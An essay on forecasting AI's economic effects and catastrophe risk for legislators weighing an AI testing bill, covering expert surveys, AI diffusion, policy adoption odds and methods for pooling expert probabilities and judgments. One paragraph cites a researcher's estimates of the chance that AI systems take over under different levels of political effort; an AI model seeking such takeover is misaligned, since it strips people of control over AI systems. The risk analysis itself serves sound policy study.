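The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because the economists gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress therefore count as agreeing about the pace, and the resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about effects. This matters because the economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario is. A quarter of them gave it 16.8% or less and another quarter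 gave it 60% or more. But growth differs by 0.6 points between the two scenarios, so a gap of 43 percentage points in that probability changes expected growth by only about 0.26 points. The 16.1% corresponds to a standard deviation between forecasters of about 0.6 points, so the merging can explain only a small part of it.

I think the result holds for economic forecasts, but it may not hold for catastrophes, which Karger and colleagues did not cover. LEAP's median expert thought an AI catastrophe this century was five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, a far larger difference than the one in growth rates. A legislator deciding on a retraining programme should probably spend her time with labour economists, but the pace of progress could matter much more for the testing bill.

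### A policy's effect, its appeal and its chances

Karger and colleagues also asked about six policies. For each one, respondents estimated the effect on growth and labour-force participation, said whether they supported it, and gave the chance that the United States would adopt it or something similar by the end of 2026. They had to ignore the political conditions in which the policy might pass when estimating its effects. The effects below are the median economist's forecasts for 2030, in percentage points.

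| Policy | Effect on annual growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Chance of adoption: economists | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retraining support | +0.1 | +0.5 | 71.8% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Better unemployment insurance | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 10% | 1% |
| Manhattan Project for AI | +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 15% | 5% |
| Universal basic income | 0 | −2.0 | 37.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
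| Tax on AI's electricity use | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 6.6% | 1% |
| Job guarantee | 0 | +1.0 | 13.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

The economists considered more than growth and participation when choosing policies. Most favoured better unemployment insurance although the median forecast was that it would change neither, and some said they valued it for stabilising society. The job guarantee had the least support among them, although it had the largest positive forecast effect on participation. Members of the public gave broadly similar forecasts, but 57.1% supported a job guarantee. They therefore probably disagree with the economists more about values, or about effects the survey did not measure, than about growth and participation.

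Respondents could also support a policy without expecting it to pass. Among superforecasters, 76.3% wanted the retraining programme, but their median estimate of its chance of adoption was 3.5%. They gave all six policies a lower chance of adoption than the economists did.

The product formula requires the probability of adoption under each AI scenario, which the survey did not ask for. Respondents gave a single chance of adoption by the end of 2026, while the scenarios describe 2030. Many wrote that rapid progress would make such policies more likely in the long run, and some thought a universal basic income would become inevitable, but these comments are not numerical and can't be combined with the 0.4% figure in a calculation. Asking for the chance of adoption by 2032 under slow and under rapid progress would have shown how much respondents think AI capability changes politics.

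### How quickly people will use it

Economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption to explain why impressive AI would raise growth so little. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay sets out the fullest version of this argument. It distinguishes inventing new AI methods from building products, deciding to use them, and diffusion, the wider spread of their use through society. Methods can improve suddenly without speeding up the later steps.

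Electricity, the main historical example, took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station to raise productivity. Factory owners gained little until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines, and then they had to change how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further in dangerous or high-stakes work. The essay cites a review of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as their risk of committing a crime, to make decisions about them. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic, a medical software company, built a more complex tool to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which made the tests far too easy. Experiences like this make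 hospitals cautious, and regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration make caution compulsory, so law already contributes to slow adoption.

The essay's figures on generative AI adoption vary greatly with the measure used. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. By share of adults, it appears to have spread faster than personal computers, which had reached 20% three years after the first mass-market model. But that comparison ignores hours of use, and a computer cost far more than a chatbot subscription.

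Karger and colleagues' respondents mostly expected use of AI at work to grow steadily. The median economist forecast that generative AI would assist 10.1% of working hours in 2030, up from an estimated 3.35% in 2024. In the rapid scenario, the forecast was 24.2%, so economists expected people to do about three-quarters of their work without AI even if AI could do most of it better. For 2050 in the same scenario, economists expected 62% and superforecasters 33%, so people who assume the same capabilities can still disagree widely about adoption.

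The case for faster change starts with the latest capability data. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026) describes a benchmark of how quickly AI agents learn. The benchmark uses tasks on which older and newer models do about equally well at the first attempt, then measures how much each model improves. By this measure, the speed of learning has doubled every three months. The Center adds that people already attribute significant layoffs to AI.

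If that trend carries over to real workplaces, it weakens one of the best arguments for slow diffusion. The essay points out that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so AI products have to improve through trial and error in each industry and sometimes in each firm. Agents that learn quickly on the job would shorten that process. But this evidence comes from a benchmark, and the essay warns that tasks that are easier to measure tend to be less like professional work. Learning in an office is also slower when each mistake costs money. I would want to see the share of working hours assisted by AI climb well above the forecasts before concluding that the old pattern of slow diffusion no longer held. The conflicting American and Danish studies show how hard it is to check whether AI caused a layoff.

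For the testing bill, the right measure of adoption depends on the harm in question. For job losses it is working hours, and the evidence for slow change is fairly good. For AI-assisted attacks on computer networks, it is the number of people with access, and by that measure adoption has been extremely fast, since 40% of American adults is roughly 100 million people. The essay's reasons for slow adoption mostly apply to organisations that bear the consequences of their errors, whereas a hacker doesn't need to redesign a factory or get approval from the Food and Drug Administration. To counter misuse, the essay proposes resilience, meaning stronger defences outside the AI system, and does not rely on slow diffusion alone.

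### The restriction that did not count

LEAP's ninth survey asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of this happening by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, and that the median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. Treated as one person's forecast, the expert medians imply a one-in-three chance of a restriction by 2030 if 2028 passes without one.

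On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended access by any foreign national to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count toward the survey question, which was about restrictions on a first release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* records that Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. If the government had acted a week earlier, the directive might have settled the question almost immediately. The government later lifted the restrictions, according to the Center for AI Safety.

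The forecasters who expected a long wait had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it. The directive fits that argument. It does not resolve the 50% forecast, but it shows legislators that a government can intervene forcefully within days of a release.

The directive needed no vote in Congress. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* expects near-term government oversight to rely on existing powers like this, because major new federal legislation may be many months or even years away, but it concludes that these powers cannot support a comprehensive system of oversight. The product formula therefore needs a definition of "no effective law", because the probability of that outcome is much lower if an emergency order counts as effective law than if only an act of Congress does.

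The period a forecast covers matters just as much. With 26 days left in 2025, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% chance that the federal government would enact a law regulating AI, or authorising its regulation, by year's end. This is compatible with LEAP's 50% because LEAP's figure covers several years, three governments and actions that need no new law. Neither figure is a forecast for the testing bill.

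### Strong bills and modest bills

A legislator often has to choose between a strong bill that will probably fail and a weaker one that might pass. Suppose a strong version of the testing bill would be worth 10, in whatever units she uses for the good it does, and has a 10% chance of passing. A modest version would be worth 3 and has a 50% chance. Their expected values are

strong: 10 × 0.10 = 1.0
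modest: 3 × 0.50 = 1.5,

so she should back the modest one. Now suppose an AI incident frightens Congress and the chances rise to 40% and 80%:

strong: 10 × 0.40 = 4.0
modest: 3 × 0.80 = 2.4.

The strong bill is now clearly better, although neither bill has changed. An adviser who says that the strong bill "isn't feasible" is making a forecast that assumes present conditions. It would be a mistake to build that forecast into a plan for the next two years.

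If she has to commit to one bill before knowing whether there will be an incident, the choice depends on how likely an incident is. The strong bill becomes the better bet once that chance passes about 24%. At 25%, the two are practically tied, at 1.75 and 1.73. But if she can keep both drafts ready and choose later, the expected value rises to

0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 4.0 = 2.125.

On these invented numbers, having a strong bill ready for a crisis is worth more than getting the original choice right. The calculation leaves out the harm a delay might allow. It also assumes that the opportunity to pass the bill will last long enough, but the Senate's talks in September 2026 went from gaining momentum to stalling in under three weeks.

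The values of 10 and 3 can also change. A strong law written before anyone understands the danger may require the wrong tests. The International AI Safety Report, as summarised in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, warns that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A modest law that produces good test results could make a later strong law more valuable and more likely to pass. It could also make a strong law less likely to pass, if legislators felt they had already dealt with AI.

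### Risk estimates that assume a political response

LEAP's catastrophe forecasts partly reflected guesses about how governments would respond. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) makes such guesses explicit. It describes five situations, from plan A, with the most political will to reduce the danger, to plan E, in which almost nobody is making a dedicated effort. Greenblatt estimates a 7% chance that AI systems take over under plan A and a 75% chance under plan E. These are one researcher's judgements from October 2025, which he has since revised, and most of the experts in the surveys would put the danger far lower. Still, the gap is so wide that a single estimate from him of "the risk from AI" would be nearly useless without stating what governments and companies will do about it.

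Most people who give a single number don't separate the two parts, and this can mislead a legislator. Imagine a forecaster who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 10% without the testing bill and 2% with it, and who gives the bill a 75% chance of passing. Her overall estimate is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

A senator who would act only on a risk above 5% hears the forecaster's estimate of 4% and votes no. If enough of his colleagues reason the same way, the bill fails and the risk is 10%. The forecaster made no mistake, but her estimate was low partly because she expected the senators to vote yes. To decide how to vote, they needed her estimates of the risk if the bill passed (2%) and if it failed (10%), a difference of eight percentage points.

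## Turning several experts' probabilities into one

A senator asks three experts for the chance that AI will cause a disaster in the next ten years if the testing bill fails. A sceptic says 0.5%, a moderate says 5% and a worried expert says 50%. The senator has weighed the harm the bill might prevent against the drawbacks of delay, and thinks the bill is worth passing if the chance is above 10%. The median of the three answers is 5%, the geometric mean of their odds gives about 6%, and the arithmetic mean is 18.5%. She would vote against the bill if she used the median or the geometric mean, and for it if she used the arithmetic mean.

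### Three kinds of middle

The median is simply the middle answer. The arithmetic mean, which statisticians call the linear pool, is the sum divided by the number of experts:

(0.5% + 5% + 50%) / 3 = 18.5%.

The geometric mean of odds, or logarithmic pool, takes more steps. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 5% becomes 5/95, or 0.0526. Multiply the three odds, take the cube root and turn the result back into a probability:

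(0.00503 × 0.0526 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.0642
0.0642 / 1.0642 = 6.0%.

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. On that scale, the step down from 5% to 0.5% is as large as the step up from 5% to about 36%, so the sceptic's answer lowers the result much more than it would lower the arithmetic mean.

| Rule | Original answers | Sceptic says 0.005% | Worried expert says 90% |
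| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.0% | 1.4% | 11.8% |
| Arithmetic mean | 18.5% | 18.3% | 31.8% |

If the sceptic said zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero whatever the others said. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) gives this as one reason for preferring the linear pool.

### When each rule is right

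*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) identifies the situations in which each rule is correct. The arithmetic mean is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. If the senator thinks exactly one of her experts understands AI, and that each is equally likely to be the one, her own probability should be 18.5%.

This may describe the AI debate fairly, since the two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration disagreed partly because of their worldviews. But giving the experts equal weights is a strong assumption. If the sceptic and the moderate share the remaining weight equally, the average passes 10% once the worried expert has more than about 15% of the total. The senator's vote then depends on whether she thinks the worried expert is more than about 15% likely to be the one who is right.

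The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean partly because expected gains and losses depend on probabilities rather than log-odds. One reply gives a counterexample in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which makes a ticket look like a bargain. Another reply describes a case with the same ten estimates, so the numbers alone can't distinguish it from the lottery, but here the tenth person is right. The ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence, and only the tenth has looked the sequence up and found it in every known variant of the COVID-19 virus.

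Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that the logarithmic pool suits experts who interpret the same evidence differently. Its main attraction is that it gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before their answers are pooled or the pooled probability is updated afterwards. Suppose a laboratory publishes a test result that all three experts consider twice as likely if a disaster is coming as if it isn't. Everyone's odds double, and the logarithmic pool rises to 11.4% in either order. The arithmetic mean is 25.7% if the experts update first and 31.2% if the senator pools first. Dietrich and List worry that people could exploit such a gap by choosing when to disclose information.

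If only one expert is right, the result should also raise the senator's trust in the worried expert, because it was more likely on that expert's view than on the sceptic's. Pooling first accounts for this change in trust, so 31.2% is then the correct figure. The gap arises because averaging the updated answers with the old weights leaves the change out.

Logarithmic pooling can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when it is applied to each event separately. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Pooling the odds for each event separately gives each a probability of 32.5%, for a total below 100%. Rescaling fixes the total, but the probability of one event then depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

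The linear pool avoids this problem, but only if each expert has the same weight on every question. A committee might want to give an engineer more weight on AI capability and a lobbyist more weight on Congress. Dietrich and List show that varying the weights by question can produce inconsistent probabilities. Asking the engineer and the lobbyist for different factors in the product formula is safer, because their answers then don't need to be averaged.

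### Experts with different evidence

An average of experts' probabilities can be too moderate when each expert knows something the others don't. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip, and both see heads. Each should then put the chance of heads on another flip at two-thirds. Any average of their probabilities is also two-thirds, but someone who knew about both flips would put the chance at three-quarters.

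If experts start from the same probability and then see entirely separate evidence (independent given the true answer), the correct method is to multiply their odds. Each expert's odds already include the starting odds, so with three experts someone has to divide the extra two copies out. If the starting probability is s,

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × ((1 − s) / s)².

The senator's three answers then give wildly different results for different starting points.

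| Shared starting probability | Pooled probability |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 8.7% |
| 1% | 72% |

The last figure is higher than 50%, the highest estimate any expert gave, because it combines the evidence behind all the estimates. An expert who moved from 1% to 50% must have seen evidence that multiplied the odds by 99. The moderate's evidence multiplied them by about five, and the sceptic's only halved them.

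Extremising is a milder correction. It multiplies the average log-odds by a factor above 1, which moves the pooled probability away from 50%. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which this improved scores in forecasting tournaments. With a factor of 1.5, the senator's 6% falls to 1.6%. This treats 50% as the starting point, which is odd for a rare disaster. If all three experts started from 1%, their answers are on balance evidence of greater danger, and applying the same factor to the distance from 1% in log-odds gives about 14%. The senator would vote against the bill at 1.6% and for it at 14%.

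How much to extremise a combined probability, or push it closer to 0 or 1, depends on how much the experts' information overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from a close team need little extremising and forecasts from widely different sources need a lot. Forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or none, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). People who study AI risk mostly read the same papers and test results, so heavy extremising would probably count much of that evidence several times. Heavy extremising makes more sense when one expert has classified intelligence and another has worked inside a developer.

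### Many experts and few sources

A large panel seems more trustworthy than three people. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the majority in a group of 99 about 98%.

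The theorem also implies that if each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 99 voters is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Experts could easily do worse than chance on a new kind of question if they all learned the same misleading rule of thumb. The theorem also assumes that people vote for what they believe, which may not be true of experts who want a particular policy.

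For AI, independence is the most doubtful condition. Suppose the 99 voters get their opinions from three reports, with 33 voters following each, and each report has an independent 60% chance of being right. The majority is now right 64.8% of the time, the same as if only three people had voted. If 60 of the voters follow one report, they decide the vote by themselves, so the majority is right 60% of the time.

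Averages have the same problem. If experts' errors are equally large and the correlation between any two is r, then n experts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. A hundred experts with a correlation of 0.1 are worth about nine, and with a correlation of 0.5 they are worth about two. When LEAP's members all saw the same low figure for current AI use before forecasting its growth, adding more members could not have corrected the error.

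The median has the same problem, because checking whether it is above 10% amounts to checking whether more than half the experts gave a number above 10%. Before counting, the senator could ask each expert which piece of evidence, if wrong, would change their answer most. If forty of them name the same benchmark, their agreement mostly reflects what that benchmark shows.

### Weighting experts by test results

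Roger Cooke's classical method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe the usual procedure. Experts answer questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, they give a low, middle and high value, chosen so that they think there is a 5% chance the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance it is above the high one.

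On ten questions, an expert should expect about one true value to fall outside the range. Three or more would do so 7% of the time through bad luck alone, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. The method uses a probability of this kind as the accuracy score. A separate information score rewards narrow ranges, and

weight = accuracy score × information score,

with a weight of zero for anyone whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. The organisers rescale the weights to add up to 1 and use them in a linear pool. Accuracy scores vary far more than information scores, so an expert can't make up for bad answers by sounding precise.

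A study of food-borne illness at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200, but the experts' middle values averaged 533, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). Combining the experts' full ranges and taking the middle of the result came much closer, even with equal weights.

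Testing experts seems worthwhile, because Colson and Cooke report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 earlier studies were statistically accurate. Cooke and colleagues used 49 studies with 530 experts to compare pools that weighted experts by their test results with pools that weighted them equally. They scored both on questions they had not used to set the weights. The pool weighted by test results had the better combined score for accuracy and narrow ranges in 42 studies. It was slightly less accurate on average, but its narrower ranges more than made up for this.

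Weighting forecasts has worked less well in economics. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes the "forecast combination puzzle", the finding that carefully estimated weights often do worse than equal ones. One explanation is that errors in estimating the weights outweigh the benefit of using them when the ideal weights are nearly equal. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) found that simple averages of economic forecasts generally beat methods that relied only on past performance. The panel of forecasters kept changing, which may have made past performance a poor guide.

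Good test questions about AI would be hard to find. Questions about next year's benchmark scores, chip sales and company revenues all depend on how fast AI progresses, so one surprise could make a careful expert wrong on most of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that the usual accuracy score treats these linked errors as separate mistakes. In simulations, a test that should reject 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

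Even a fair test could favour the wrong expert. The sceptic might be excellent at forecasting chip sales but have no special insight into disasters. Weights of 60% for the sceptic, 30% for the moderate and 10% for the worried expert would lower the average to 6.8%. Before voting on that figure, the senator would need a reason to think that skill at forecasting chip sales carries over to forecasting disasters.

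### Letting the experts talk

Experts can also influence one another before anyone pools their answers. Delphi studies do this anonymously. Saeri and colleagues chose the method for their study of AI risks partly to remove disagreements caused by misread definitions, and partly to limit conformity and deference to status. In a facilitated discussion, the experts talk directly, which makes it easier to question someone's reasons but also reveals who is senior.

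Suppose the senator's experts see one another's answers, and the sceptic moves up to 2% while the worried expert comes down to 20%. The median is still 5% and the geometric mean of odds is still about 6%, but the arithmetic mean has fallen from 18.5% to 9%, so the bill now fails under all three rules. The new figure is better if the worried expert had misread the question. But if she moved only because she disliked being so far from the others, the senator no longer sees the group's strongest warning.

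Anonymity protects an expert from a famous colleague's disapproval, but she can still see that she is the odd one out. Colson and Cooke warn that methods based on group interaction can fail to overcome troublesome group dynamics. Interaction doesn't always lead to conformity, though. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration hardly changed their estimates. Organisers can also skip discussion. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts gave their estimates confidentially to a facilitator, who combined them with Cooke's method. This removes peer pressure, but it also means that experts can't notice when a colleague has misread the question.

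I would publish the first-round answers next to the final ones, with a reason for every large change. A change made in response to a new argument deserves more trust than one made only after seeing the group's average. Once experts have shared their private evidence, there is also less reason to extremise the pooled probability (move it closer to 0 or 1), because each answer already takes account of what the others knew.

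### Whether the number means anything

A critic could say that pooling experts' probabilities is pointless, because no AI disaster of the relevant kind has ever happened and the pooled figure measures nothing. Some of the literature on expert judgement supports the critic. Colson and Cooke say the ideal subject for expert judgement is something like the toxicity of a new substance in humans, which nobody can measure directly but scientists can estimate from related measurements. They add that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour. An AI disaster depends on what developers, governments and criminals do. Saeri and colleagues describe their own percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies.

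The usual reply is that the senator has to vote anyway. If she votes no because the risk is unknowable, she votes the same way as someone who puts the chance below 10%. I think this reply is right, but her vote implies only that the chance is on one side of 10%, and only if she weighed the harms correctly. It does not show that the experts know anything, or that 6% is a better estimate than 18.5%.

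She could also combine the answers into a range instead of a single number. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, discuss rules that turn 20% and 40% into the whole interval between them. For her experts, the interval would run from 0.5% to 50%. If her threshold were 0.3%, the whole interval would lie above it and she could vote for the bill without choosing a pooling rule. With a threshold of 10%, which lies inside the interval, she still has to decide how far she trusts the worried expert.

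## Why pooled facts and pooled values can contradict the experts

The decision on the testing bill depends on several facts and on values. A committee can sensibly pool its advisers' views on each and still reach a verdict that all the advisers reject.

### Three advisers who all say no

Suppose a senator will back the testing bill only if three premises are true: dangerous capabilities are near, deployment will outrun safeguards, and the bill can pass. She asks a technical, a commercial and a political adviser whether each premise is true.

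| | Danger is near | Deployment will outrun safeguards | The law can pass | Back the bill? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical adviser | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Commercial adviser | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Political adviser | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

All three advisers would reject the bill, each because they reject a different premise. But each premise has the support of two advisers, so if the senator follows the majority on each one and then applies her own rule, she backs the bill. This can happen even though every adviser reasons correctly, because each majority is a different pair of people.

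The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) uses the scholars' example of a contract case, in which the defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and his behaviour was of a kind that would breach it. One judge accepts both premises, another accepts only the first, and the third accepts only the second. The defendant wins if the judges vote on liability but loses if they vote on each premise.

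List and Pettit give another example of the pattern in the senator's table. Three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the guard would work and that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three workers vote against buying it.

A different voting rule might seem to be the answer, but List and Pettit prove that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

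- It works for every combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are complete and consistent.
- It treats all the people alike.
- It treats all the propositions alike, so two propositions with the same supporters get the same verdict.
- Its verdicts cover every question, never contradict one another, and include whatever follows from them.

The proof needs only two separate propositions, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim. A committee that wants coherent verdicts on everything therefore has to give up something else, for example by letting the chair decide or by voting only on the premises.

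Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, shows that the same conflict can arise when people give probabilities, which distinguish a 51% belief from a 99% one, instead of yes-or-no answers. Suppose two partners consider an investment that returns ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 10% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance of success at 9%, just too low to invest. If they average their probabilities for each event, they get 50% and 50%, which raises the chance of success to 25%, easily enough to invest. Averaging their final answers would have left it at 9%. A different pooling rule fixes this example, but Nehring proves that for some more complicated events, no rule that pools each event separately and treats the partners alike can always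 avoid the conflict.

### Trusting each specialist in their own field

Instead of following the majority, the senator might ask the technical adviser about danger, the commercial adviser about deployment and the political adviser about Congress. Each says yes, so she would again back a bill that all three reject.

*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives a similar example about climate. Half of a committee are experts on whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a critical threshold, and the other half are experts on whether emissions above that threshold would cause global warming. Each half answers yes to its own question and no to the other. The committee has promised to follow its experts on each question, so it must conclude that there will be global warming, even though every member denies it.

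They prove that this can happen whenever the propositions are closely enough connected, as the senator's are. For such propositions, any rule that accepts every combination of consistent opinions, gives two or more people the final say on at least one question each, and always respects unanimous judgements will sometimes contradict itself. The name "liberal paradox" comes from a 1970 result by the economist Amartya Sen, who found a similar clash between unanimous preferences and people's rights over their private lives.

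The conflict disappears if even one adviser always defers to the others in their fields. If the technical adviser accepted his colleagues' answers on deployment and Congress, he would agree with all three premises and back the bill, so the rejection would no longer be unanimous. The conflict also disappears if one adviser has no opinion on questions in the others' fields. A technical adviser with no view on deployment or Congress has no grounds for rejecting the bill, since both of those premises might be true.

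If nobody defers or abstains, the senator has to choose between the specialists' separate answers and their shared verdict. Dietrich and List point out that for expert judgements, unlike liberal rights, this choice is partly about which method is more likely to give the true answer. That depends on how much the specialists know outside their own fields.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that each premise starts out as likely to be true as false, and that advisers are right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% of the time outside it. Assume too that their errors are independent, and so are the premises. In the table, the two outsiders on each premise disagree and cancel out. Each premise is then 90% likely to be true, and the chance that all three are true is

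0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%.

The senator should ignore the unanimous verdict here, because each "no" came from somebody speaking outside their field.

Now suppose each adviser's one "no" is about their own field instead. The totals are the same, with two votes to one for every premise and three to none against the bill. But each premise is now only 20% likely to be true, and the chance that all three are true is under 1%. If the advisers are instead right 70% of the time on every question, each premise is 70% likely to be true and the chance that all three are true is 34%. Then every majority is probably right about its premise, and the unanimous rejection of the bill is probably right too.

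The senator therefore needs to know who answered no to each question, because she can't tell from the totals alone whether the chance is 73% or below 1%.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

So far the advisers have disagreed only about facts. When they also have different values, they can agree on a bill for reasons that contradict each other.

Adviser A thinks there is an 80% chance that frontier systems will soon be dangerous. She values the testing bill at +5 if they are, because the tests would catch the danger, and at −10 if they aren't, because the delay would be pure waste. Adviser B puts the danger at 20%. He values the bill at −10 if the systems are dangerous, because he thinks a country can't afford to fall three months behind its rivals in building something so powerful. If they are harmless, he values it at +5, as a cheap way to win public trust. Their expected values are

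A: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = +2
B: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = +2,

so both support the bill. If the senator averages their beliefs, the chance of danger is 50%. If she averages their values, the bill is worth −2.5 whether there is danger or not. Her expected value is −2.5, and she opposes a bill that both of her advisers want.

The geometric mean of odds also gives 50% here, so changing the pooling rule would make no difference. If she weights the advisers unequally but uses the same weights for beliefs and values, the result stays negative until one adviser has more than about 87% of the weight.

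A and B support the bill only because they disagree about the danger. If they talked and both settled on 50%, each would expect the bill to have a value of −2.5 and would oppose it. If they both learned the truth, one of them would find that the bill does harm by their own standards.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement that rests on conflicting reasons spurious unanimity. The Pareto principle requires society to prefer one option to another if everyone in it does. Mongin argues that the principle has no force when people's reasons conflict, and gives the example of a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some expect the bridge to sweep away a way of life they consider backward, which they would welcome. Others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave a way of life they treasure intact. An international organisation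 has offered to pay, so cost is not an issue. In Mongin's view, the agreement gives the organisation no reason either to build the bridge or not to build it, because a preference is only as good as the reasons for it and these reasons conflict.

The conflict is older than the name. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, consider a group that chooses the option with the highest expected value. They assume that

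- the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values;
- when all the members hold the same belief, the group holds it too;
- the group never chooses an option when everyone would prefer another.

They prove that the group's beliefs must then copy those of one member, whatever the others think. Mongin describes a related theorem in which no rule is possible if the last assumption is strengthened to also cover cases where some people are indifferent.

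A reversed bill shows how the trap works. Imagine a bill that would lead, if there is danger, to the outcome that the testing bill leads to if there is none, and the other way round. Both advisers expect −7 from it, so both prefer the testing bill. Let the group's probability of danger be p, and let u and v be the values it gives to the testing bill with and without danger. The group values the testing bill more than the reversed bill by

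(2p − 1) × (u − v).

This is positive only if p is above one half and u is greater than v, as A thinks, or if p is below one half and v is greater than u, as B thinks. So the group must side with the same adviser on both the danger and the values. If it averages their views, as the senator did, it rates the two bills equally, although both advisers strongly prefer the same one. The full proofs use more comparisons of this kind to rule out subtler compromises.

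Later work avoids this problem by weakening the unanimity condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require the group to follow unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities, and find that the group can then average both beliefs and values. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) adds the requirement that the group respond to new evidence as a rational individual would. The group should then average values arithmetically and combine beliefs geometrically. Neither method would save the testing bill in the example, since both can still produce the senator's −2.5.

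Even agreement about the facts can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn, put it back, and say whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. If 5% of the balls are white, someone who draws a white one will think the other person probably didn't, and give "even" a 5% chance. When both people say that odd is more likely, an observer can work out that both drew white balls. The total is therefore two, and their unanimous judgement is certainly wrong. They would realise this themselves if they heard each other's answers. Two testers who have each seen one warning sign, and each think it is an isolated fault, could be in the same position.

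### Experts for facts, officials for values

A common proposal is for experts to estimate only the danger and the bill's effects, while elected officials decide how much each effect matters. This keeps beliefs and values separate, as Hylland and Zeckhauser assume, and accepts that officials will sometimes overrule unanimous expert advice. The proposal has democratic appeal because nobody elected A or B to decide what three months of delay is worth.

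The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. offers a more careful version in *The Honest Broker* (2007). He describes four roles for experts. A pure scientist does research without regard to its use, and a science arbiter answers officials' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for a particular policy and so narrows the choice. An honest broker sets out a range of policies and their likely consequences, then lets officials choose according to their own values. For the testing bill, honest brokers would describe a strong version, a modest one and no bill at all, with forecasts for each. Pielke thinks a varied panel can usually do this better than one person. He especially criticizes advocates who present their politics as if it followed from the science.

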